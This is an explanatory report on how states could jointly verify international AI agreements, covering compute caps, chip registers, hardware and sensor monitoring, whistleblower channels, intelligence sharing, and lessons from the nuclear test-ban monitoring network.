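# Shared international verification of AI agreements

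## What is AI verification, and what would it mean to share it?

AI verification is how the parties to an AI agreement judge whether the others are complying with it. Governments rarely accept limits on a technology of strategic value unless they can check that their rivals accept them too, and better ways of checking have sometimes made agreements possible. For example, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), new verification methods late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic deals and eventually allowed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. AI has no such treaty yet, so the problem is easiest to explain with an invented case.

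Suppose that twenty states agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and the calculations they do on them. Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. The finished model then answers its users, a stage called inference, which the cap does not cover. The states set the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only five of the twenty states host large data centres.

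Each of the twenty states now needs to know where the chips in those five countries are and what each large group of chips is being used for. It needs to know whether any training run has passed the cap, including a run that a developer has split across several sites, perhaps in two countries. It also needs some assurance that nobody in any of the twenty states is running a large cluster in secret. If the agreement also set safety rules, the states would need to know what the resulting models can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report on verification lists this alongside the location and use of chips.

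Most of the twenty states could not find this out alone. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant but not the calculations inside. For this reason, Harack and colleagues conclude that methods which need no cooperation from the other side are of limited use. The verifying states would therefore have to ask for access. If each of the twenty insisted on its own, every host would receive nineteen foreign delegations, and the agreement would need ninety-five separate inspection arrangements. Even with access, a state with no chip engineers would learn little from its visit.

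In the literature, the prover is the state or company that must show its compliance, and the verifier is the state or body that checks it. The five host states are both provers and verifiers. The other fifteen mostly verify, though each may also have to show that it is hiding nothing. Checking usually starts with a declaration, the prover's own statement of its chips, data centres or model runs.

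### Why agreements centre on chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to build a model. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and send anywhere, so an inspector who found no copy would have proved very little. Compute is easier to track because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons to focus on compute: advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are detectable, governments can deny people access to it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it. The board says that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips require, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to manufacture them. A group of states that wanted to follow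 every new chip from the factory to its data centre would therefore have few factories to watch.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is also more promising than searching for data centres, mainly because of distributed training, in which many sites train one model together. A state that wanted to cheat could split a forbidden training run among clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, none of which would stand out.

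The focus on compute has weaknesses. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so counting them shows how much capacity exists but not whether anyone has broken the rule. Scher and Thiergart accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same number of operations, so a cap that covers dangerous models today will miss some of them later unless the parties keep lowering it. Compliance with a low cap is much harder to verify.

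### Declared and undeclared activity

Verifiers must check that declared activity is what the prover claims and that nothing large is missing from the declaration.

Suppose one host declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and lists a month of work on them. Inspectors can begin by matching the identifiers on the chips to the declared inventory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes this method. The next step is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as it can, and the host then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

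As a rough example, assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The site has 14.4 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so once the verifier has confirmed 7.5 million of them, too few remain for a run at the cap. But unexplained hours add up across months, sites and borders. Someone has to compare the registers of all five hosts, or a run split between two of them could go unnoticed in both.

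The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on a data centre's cables that store a cryptographic commitment to all traffic in and out. A commitment is a short string that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. The verifier later picks records at random and challenges the prover to produce the originals for a check in a secure facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1%, 3,200 challenges give about 96%, however much traffic the data centre handles. Sampling can test only records that exist, so the devices are meant to capture all the traffic. The design does not cover undeclared clusters.

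Those clusters are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish new chips that go missing between factory and data centre from existing chips in unreported places, and they expect the search for existing chips to fail first as caps fall. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, the research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search could find more. Owners are easier to identify than locations, and Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

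Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, which is enough for some 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to recognise, because the cooling equipment for a thousand chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, whose classifier missed four facilities, all smaller than that. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

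How easily a state could cheat undetected depends heavily on the level of the cap. At the assumed chip speed, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and it would be about the smallest cluster that satellites can find. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips would reach the cap in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the state would have to hide 100,000 chips for more than nine months. For smaller sites, the verifier needs other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests inspections of suspect buildings, the records of firms that supply data-centre equipment, and whistleblowers. Few of the twenty states could gather all of that in another state's territory.

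### Proof and secrecy

A host state could end most doubts about its compliance by opening its data centres completely, including their code, training data and model weights. But this would expose its companies' trade secrets and, if its armed forces and intelligence services used the same machines, even more sensitive information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance will make it less secure. They regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine. Even the location and capacity of a data centre can reveal strategically valuable information, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out.

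Verifiers also have information they need to keep secret. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain knowledge that should not spread. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that a developer who sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass.

One response is to have computer code inspect the prover's private data. Both sides read and agree on the code beforehand, and the verifier receives only the result. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers what they see, the code can be written to keep nothing beyond that result. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden during processing and proves which code ran, already makes this possible for commercial models. But Harack would not rely on current versions against a determined effort by the United States or China, which the twenty-state agreement would have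 to withstand.

Physical access can often stand in for technology that is not ready, as Scher and Thiergart stress, but hosts are more reluctant to give access than anything else, so this substitute is hardest to obtain where states most need it. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Others are less sure. The UN board reports that expert opinions on checks built into the chips themselves range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

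### Four degrees of sharing

Under national build-out, each of the twenty states would build a complete system with its own inspectors, sensors, test laboratories and analysts. The alternative is pooled verification, in which several states jointly own, fund, run or rely on some or all of the people, equipment, data and test results.

The lightest form is **shared standards and designs**. The parties agree on how to count chips, what a declaration must contain, and how to build a camera or network device that reveals tampering. Each party then buys and runs its own equipment. Under national build-out, every state would repeat the design work, and a host might face nineteen incompatible sets of demands.

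With **shared data**, the parties put declarations, satellite images, chip-sale records and test results into a common store, and each draws its own conclusions. A state that verifies alone knows only what it has collected or what an ally chooses to pass on. This is a serious handicap in checking the cap on training, because the chip-hours of all five hosts must be added together.

The parties could go further and share **facilities and staff**. They might send one joint inspection team instead of nineteen separate ones, or run sensitive checks in a neutral data centre, which the UN board describes as one the parties build together and physically secure. The host would then have to trust one arrangement with its secrets, rather than deal with a separate laboratory for each verifier if each country built its own. A leak or flaw in the shared arrangement would affect everyone.

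In all these forms, each government still decides for itself whether the others have complied. **A shared body that reports findings** would instead gather and weigh the evidence, then tell members its conclusions. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with what AI would need. A state without its own analysts gains most from such a body, since national build-out would leave it with no finding, or only a powerful ally's. A state with large intelligence services gains less and may well keep its own system too.

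As of late November 2026, there appears to be no AI agreement in force under which states jointly verify compliance. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by Government.nl in November 2026, which called for urgent results on verification. They also committed to common technical standards and a shared repository of test findings, but they created no means of checking one another. The United States and China have not signed it, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders, only asks UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". The United States and China have their own dialogue, which is to cover testing practices and a channel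 for warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their presidents also agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement that included this agreement, so other states have no text to check it against.

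## Which parts of the work can countries share?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, sorts verification methods into six layers. Three rely on equipment (security features in the chips, network taps and analogue sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. This means establishing whether the prover ran the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres.

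A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. If a verification layer would detect a false record 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, the state will hide a cluster, and the layer's real detection rate is 30%. Extra layers help if they fail for different reasons. If two independent layers each detect a hidden cluster 30% of the time, at least one of them would detect it 51% of the time.

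### How the six layers detect a breach

Chips can help verify their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software can sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. The verifier compares the certificates with the declaration and looks for chip time that no certificate covers. This needs little on site, though inspectors would still have to examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced some of the necessary features, but the security of these features is doubtful. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

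Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. The verifier reruns pieces of the sampled work on secure machines and checks whether the traffic fits the declared job. The cable devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose belong to this layer. Every server or rack needs a tap, and inspectors need to check each one. One server connection can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps cannot keep everything. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them. As of mid-2025, nobody had worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

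Analogue sensors measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much work the chips did and compares the estimate with the work the prover declared. The prover can cheat if its chips run more efficiently than the verifier assumes. Suppose the verifier assumes that chips run at 40% of their theoretical peak, but the prover has secretly reached 50%. The prover can then finish its declared work in four-fifths of the time. At the 20,000-chip site in the earlier example, that frees 2.9 million chip-hours a month, enough over two months for a training run at the cap. The verifier could assume a higher efficiency, but then an honest prover with slower code could not account for all its chip time. Engineers can add sensors to existing chips, one per rack for a rough reading or one per chip for a precise one. The verifier also needs secure machines,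 on site or elsewhere, to rerun samples of the declared work.

Whistleblower programmes are more likely to expose a breach when more people must keep it secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If the developer could confine the secret to twenty people, that chance would fall to 18%, and a government would choose those twenty for their loyalty. AI systems that take over engineering work could shrink the group further. A programme can run with existing technology and needs only an office near the developer where staff can talk safely.

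In staff interviews, the verifier looks for answers that conflict with each other or with the declaration. This can expose a breach even when no one wants to report it, but a well-prepared group may lie consistently. Better lie detection would help, though Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Interviews need access to staff and an agreed list of topics, and states could begin them quickly.

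National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking to answer all four questions without the prover's cooperation or an official presence on site. These methods are old and well developed, but nobody outside the agencies knows how well they would work against a secret AI project.

### What exists in 2026

The chip features have come closer to use in verification than the other equipment layers. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, piloted confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing. Developers have also released a limited version of the signed certificates as open-source software. In March 2026, however, MIRI judged that chip security could not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's secret signing key.

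Taps and sensors have made less progress. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside, and announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Two years later, in November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

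Governments could now use the layers that rely on people and physical inspections, which MIRI thinks could begin almost immediately. Both still need an agreement that gives foreign verifiers access. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can make such agreements.

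### Nine functions and four tests

Each layer combines several kinds of work, some much easier to share than others. For example, a tap needs a design, which twenty states can use as easily as one. It also requires a visit to a particular building, whose owner may object to the visitors. Four tests help to separate these kinds of work.

If one copy can serve many users, sharing saves money. If the work must take place on the prover's territory, the host has to consent, which favours a single joint arrangement. If the work requires secrets that states will not pool, they can share only the output. If an error harms only the state that made it, each state can take its own risks, but an error that harms everyone calls for a common standard and an independent way to check the result.

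| Function | Does one copy serve many? | Must it sit on the prover's territory? | Does it need secrets that states will not pool? | Whom does a wrong result harm? | What states could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and vetting devices | Yes, one design fits many sites | No | Few, since most of the design can be public | Everyone, because each site has the same flaw | Nearly all of it, if each state can test samples |
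| Keeping a chip register | Yes, and each new country makes it more useful | No, though inspectors must count chips there | Some: sites and owners, but no code or models | Everyone, because a missing chip could be used against any of them | Nearly all of it, with limits on who sees exact sites |
| Remote sensing | Yes, many analysts can use one image | No | Only for military and intelligence satellites | Mainly the state that misreads the image | Commercial images and the tools to read them |
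| On-site inspection | Yes, one visit can replace nineteen | Yes | Inspectors may see the host's secrets | Everyone who relies on the visit | The team and its report, if the host accepts them |
| Confidential analysis | Yes, one facility can serve many verifiers | No, a neutral site is possible | Yes, but the machines can withhold them from the verifiers | Everyone who relies on it, and the prover if data leaks | The facility and its results |
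| Testing models | Yes, for the same version of a model | No | Model weights and dangerous test questions | Everyone who relies on the result | Methods and most results |
| Collecting intelligence | Only the finished reports | Often, but covertly | Yes: sources and methods | Everyone who acts on a false report | Selected reports |
| Judging compliance | No, because states weigh risks differently | No | Sometimes, when a case rests on intelligence | Everyone, since a false charge could end the agreement | The evidence and findings |
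| Responding to a breach | Partly: joint penalties are stronger, but each state controls its own | No | Few | Everyone | Plans and coordination |

These ratings are judgements, and better devices could change some of them. They suggest that where a function takes place affects whether states can share it less than one might expect. Inspectors have to enter the prover's territory, but one team can still work for twenty states. Judging compliance can happen anywhere, but it is among the hardest functions to share. States can generally share fact-gathering more easily than decisions about what the facts mean.

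*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, divides the work in a similar way. It assigns verification and cross-border arrangements to international coordination, and leaves national governments and markets to enforce rules on running models. Digital signatures are its best example of something countries can share. Once states agree whose signatures they recognise and how to manage the keys, any of them can check a certificate signed in another country.

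A country can use a shared system without having a say in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could leave poorer countries with verification infrastructure they can use but cannot govern. In the twenty-state example, the fifteen states without large data centres could receive every report and still have no influence over what the inspectors look for.

### A shared register of chips

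Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. The manufacturer would record a unique identifier for each chip at the factory. Later entries would record the chip's packaging, sale, installation, any move and destruction. The verifier would check random samples at each stage, and cameras would show that installed chips stay where they are. The parties could exempt owners of only a few chips.

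Separate national registers would miss some kinds of cheating. Suppose one host reports exporting 5,000 chips to another, but only 4,000 arrive. Nobody would notice unless someone compared the two registers. A host could also show inspectors chips that another country has already counted, perhaps with copied identifiers. In a common register, the same identifier would appear twice. The parties could keep their records in separate places, but they would need a shared format and the right to compare all of the records.

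Chips that already exist are harder to register. Owners would have to declare them when the agreement began, and inspectors would confirm as many as they could. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the register then recorded every new chip, states would need to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no new ones could reach a secret site. The first count is therefore especially important, because if a state left 10,000 chips out of it, later tracking would not reveal them.

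Verifiers could replace some visits with remote checks of where chips are. A server sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to servers in several countries narrow the area, and one network of servers could run these checks for all twenty states. But if a host extracted a chip's secret key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

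Hosts may object to listing their sites, since an enemy could use the register to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. Under a cautious design, all members might see how many chips each country holds, while only inspectors see the exact addresses.

States could also keep national registers and review each other's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force as a model. Its members adopt common rules against money laundering and submit to peer review, without a formal treaty. Similar reviews for AI would examine whether a national regulator does its job properly. This indirect verification offers little protection if the government itself is hiding chips.

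### Intelligence from sources that nobody else can check

The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An AI agreement would probably depend on these agencies too, because states have spent decades building them and few states would authorise an international body to spy on them. Countries would therefore need to decide how a shared body should use the intelligence its members collect.

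Suppose one member tells the body that a warehouse in a host state contains 10,000 undeclared chips. To protect its source, the member removes everything that would show how it knows. The body and nineteen other governments then cannot tell whether the report is true, mistaken or invented. Some of those governments may distrust the member more than they distrust the host.

The safest way to use such a report is as grounds for an inspection. If inspectors find the chips in the warehouse, the case no longer depends on the source. If they find nothing, the report may have been wrong, or the host may have moved the chips in time. A member could also invent a report to get inspectors into a rival's military site. The body could guard against this by asking for some supporting evidence, such as power records or satellite images, before it requests a visit, although a well-hidden site might leave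 no such evidence.

The body would not pass on some of the information it received. Under the intelligence agencies' "third party rule", the recipient of a secret may not share it without the supplier's consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this practice as a precedent for its own rules on handling information. In a body with twenty members, officials might know of a suspected breach that they could not disclose to most of the governments they serve.

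Under the draft, the two most powerful members, the United States and China, would each run an independent verification effort rather than rely on pooled intelligence. The shared body would support both efforts and give both countries unfiltered information. As in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the parties would also agree not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

States with weak intelligence services could also rely on other countries' monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each wants to catch the other breaking the agreement. This would work best for breaches that matter to both powers. A great power might keep quiet about an ally's breach, or about a rival's if speaking would expose a valuable informant. A small state that fears its neighbour could then get no warning, which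 gives it good reason to want a shared body with its own inspectors.

### A whistleblower channel outside the state

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report their employer to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act extends the Union's existing protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Fist and colleagues want the US Congress to pass protections too. These laws would do little for an engineer whose government had ordered a forbidden training run. The engineer would need to tell someone abroad, and in many countries that could lead to an espionage charge.

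The parties could solve the legal problem by agreeing in advance to a narrow channel. In one possible design, described by Baker and colleagues, the prover regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit lasts the same time, so the prover cannot tell from its length who had more to say. Each employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a screen hidden from both sides, and tells the verifier whether they are accurate. The verifier takes away only a cryptographic commitment to the text, which shows that the employee saw the declaration the prover filed. Both sides agree on the questions beforehand, and employees can tell the prover if an interviewer asks for trade secrets.

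The prover might leave the most knowledgeable people off its list. The verifier can compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask visitors questions that someone in their supposed job should be able to answer. It can also interview construction workers, chip suppliers and finance staff, since a hidden data centre needs all of them.

A shared office has a clear advantage in conducting interviews. A host country would suspect another state's office of using them to recruit spies, and may find an international body easier to accept. Baker and colleagues also propose a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries as interviewers.

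Sharing a whistleblower programme also creates a danger, since one disloyal official could expose every whistleblower in it. An international office has no territory, so a member state would have to promise asylum. Rewards are simpler to share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. A shared fund could pay similar rewards, but only after independent confirmation, to discourage false accusations.

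### Sharing evidence without sharing the verdict

A shared body might report that a host has failed to account for seven million chip-hours, just enough for a run at the cap in the earlier example. Others can check this finding, but governments that accept every fact in the report may still disagree about whether the host has broken the agreement, because that is a judgement.

Suppose a host that cheated would be ten times as likely to have the missing hours as one that kept poor records. A government that previously put the chance of cheating at 2% should now put it at about 17%, and one that began at 20% should now put it at about 71%. Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. They may also differ on how sure they need to be, since a military rival of the host has more to lose from a missed breach than a distant trading partner does.

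This is a strong reason to expect states with a lot at stake to keep the final judgement for themselves. The IAEA is a partial precedent. It assesses compliance, but when it finds an apparent breach, it mainly refers the case to states, usually through the UN Security Council, and they decide what to do. However, if judgement were left entirely to governments, a powerful state could declare a breach when it suited its policy. A public finding from a shared body, published with its methods and degree of confidence, would make that harder.

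Much of the work between a finding and a verdict is clearing up doubts. Baker and colleagues list steps the verifier can take, in order of severity. It can ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, request more intrusive checks, or demand that the prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation. If doubts remain, states can impose a partial penalty, so that a prover cannot build a large breach out of many small, ambiguous ones. A shared body could take the first two steps under rules agreed in advance. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for such consultations. Few hosts would let the body shut down a data centre on its own authority, because the losses could be very large.

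Governments would also keep control of sanctions and export controls, since only they can impose them. But engineers could design chips that slow down unless they receive a regular licence, which would let whoever issued the licences punish a breach directly. The issuer could also disable a rival's data centres for other reasons. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any refusal. Another is to let the verifier see each licence but not block it, which helps to reveal hidden chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would let an international body impose a milder penalty by suspending a persistent offender's certification, after which the offender's systems would lose some of their ability to work with those of compliant states.

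## Could countries share sensors and data, as they do for nuclear tests?

Governments already share a network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions and gives every member the same evidence. The network monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has spent almost three decades building and running the network. The CTBTO collects and analyses the data, and each government decides for itself what the data prove.

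### How the test-ban network works

According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. About 90% of them already work. The 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations detect very low sound in the air. Another 80 stations collect radioactive particles or gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

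The treaty lists a location for every station. The CTBTO surveys the site, usually chooses a builder by international tender and certifies the finished station. A local institution then runs it under contract, so the design has to guard against interference by the host. Detectors on the casings reveal tampering, and each station adds a digital signature to its data so that analysts in Vienna can tell if anyone altered it on the way.

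Satellite and land links carry the data to Vienna within seconds. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that computers there look for signals at each station and work out which came from the same event. Members receive an automatic list of events after one hour, and fuller lists after four and six hours as more stations contribute. Analysts then correct the automatic results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces can take weeks to arrive, because the wind has to carry them to a station. The centre uses weather models to identify the area they may have come from.

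Members can get all the raw data as well as the bulletins. More than 100 national data centres, often at earthquake institutes or radiation agencies, are connected to the network and can repeat the analysis. The CTBTO offers software and training to countries that lack the expertise. Each state makes what the CTBTO calls the "final judgement" on a suspicious event.

North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 shows how fast the system is. CTBTO (2017) reported that the first automatic detection, at 03:30 UTC, used 36 seismic stations. Members received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. That analysis placed the event at North Korea's test site and estimated its magnitude at 5.8, which further analysis raised to 6.1. More than 100 facilities registered the explosion, according to CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests*.

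A station run by Norway's seismic institute, NORSAR, recorded the explosion's seismic waves after they had travelled 7,360 km in about 11 minutes, which gave the same time for the explosion. NORSAR added in *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) that seismic data alone could not confirm North Korea's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb.

Proving that an explosion was nuclear takes longer. According to the CTBTO, proof of North Korea's first test, in 2006, came two weeks later, when a station 7,500 km away in Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas. After the 2017 test, the CTBTO looked for traces in samples from Ussuriysk, Russia, downwind of the site (Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Evidence about one country's test can therefore depend on a station that another country controls.

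### Trials before the treaty

Scientists designed and tried out much of this network before governments had agreed on a ban. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War alliances and from neutral states. They had to agree on how countries could monitor a ban, but not on whether a ban was desirable.

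The group held three large trials. In 1984, more than thirty countries exchanged short summaries of the signals at their stations. In 1991, they exchanged the full recordings too, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. In the trial that began in January 1995, stations sent continuous data to a single prototype centre near Washington. By then diplomats were negotiating the treaty and could base its monitoring system on one already running.

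Countries could test AI sensors in the same way before they agree on any limit. A commercial data centre could volunteer, declare some of its work and let teams from several countries try to detect the rest. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes voluntary pilots of this kind in working Australian data centres, and presents Australia as a credible contributor to a shared verification body. Rival governments could take part without accepting a limit, and they would learn how often the sensors fail before relying on them for anything important.

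### What happened when Russian stations went silent

A host can switch off a station on its own territory. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and released radiation. Over the following days, at least four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Their operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that countries supplied such data voluntarily. Many Western analysts suspected that Russia wanted to conceal what the radioactive material would reveal about a nuclear-powered missile. Later that month, two of the stations came back online and began to send the missing data.

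The digital signatures could not help here, because they protect only the data that a host chooses to send. But everyone could see that the stations had stopped sending data, and other stations in the network recorded seismic and sound waves from the explosion.

An AI agreement would have less of this protection. If the power meter at a data centre stops working, no meter in a neighbouring country can replace it. At the 20,000-chip site in the earlier example, a two-week gap would leave 6.7 million chip-hours unobserved, almost enough for a training run at the cap. The parties could treat any period without data as unconfirmed chip time. They could also require each meter to store its own readings, and they could give inspectors the right to visit after a few hours without data. The host would then gain little from cutting the connection.

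### Sharing satellites and aircraft

Satellites don't need a host country, so no host can switch them off. In 1978, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency under the United Nations. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced spy satellites, so other countries had to rely on what those two chose to tell them. In 1981, a UN expert group reported that the agency was technically feasible and that international law did not forbid it. The group suggested that the agency start by interpreting images from other countries' satellites, then build its own ground stations, and only later launch its own satellites.

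Both superpowers opposed the plan. The United States doubted that an agency with so many members could interpret images impartially and protect sensitive information. The Soviet Union argued that verification was a matter for the parties to each treaty. The plan would also have reduced the advantage both countries had from seeing what others could not.

Governments never created the agency, but Western European states opened a joint centre for interpreting satellite images in Spain in the early 1990s, and the European Union took it over in 2002. Companies now sell detailed images to anyone, including the IAEA. The twenty states could therefore begin with a small shared office that buys and interprets images, without needing a superpower's permission. They would still depend on the companies, whose governments could block the sale of images of a sensitive area.

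The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory at short notice. Members agreed on how much detail the cameras could show and inspected each other's aircraft and sensors in advance. Crews from the visiting and host countries flew together. The host received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. Several NATO countries also shared a camera pod that fitted their transport aircraft, so each could make flights without buying a complete system.

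The Open Skies Treaty lost its two most important members when the United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. Before it withdrew, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States, and it did not get the assurances it wanted. A host that gives data to a group must trust every member not to pass it on to outsiders.

### Why a computation is harder to detect than an explosion

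An underground nuclear test releases its energy almost instantly, and some of this energy travels through the rock as waves that distant stations can record. A data centre running at 10 megawatts takes a month to use about the same energy as a six-kiloton bomb releases, roughly 2.6 × 10¹³ joules. Nearly all of that energy leaves the building as heat. Measuring the heat can show how much electricity the chips used, but very little about what they calculated.

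Remote sensors are therefore better at finding data centres than at checking what happens inside them. Scher and Thiergart note that infrared images can help find them because the chips run constantly and may keep the building at a steady temperature all day. But they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. The best visible clue is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but may need an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so the towers would look out of place beside such a small building. Aircraft can photograph the same equipment more closely, but the host country can refuse to let them in.

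Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also draw power steadily, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records. Verifiers would also need electricity companies in the host state to cooperate. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share. It adds that the power lines of very large sites are visible from space.

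Countries could pool all of this data in one centre, much as they pool seismic data to detect nuclear tests. The centre would list suspicious buildings, but someone would still have to find out what was inside them.

### Can a power meter recognise training?

A sensor next to a chip can reveal much more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, measuring the current 10 million times a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 publicly downloadable AI models or did one of 25 other activities, including sitting idle. A program trained on some of the recordings sorted the rest into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in the recordings used to train it.

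Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in the chip's power use when the program updates the model's weights, a step inference doesn't have. Power use dips because the chip spends more of that time waiting for its memory than calculating.

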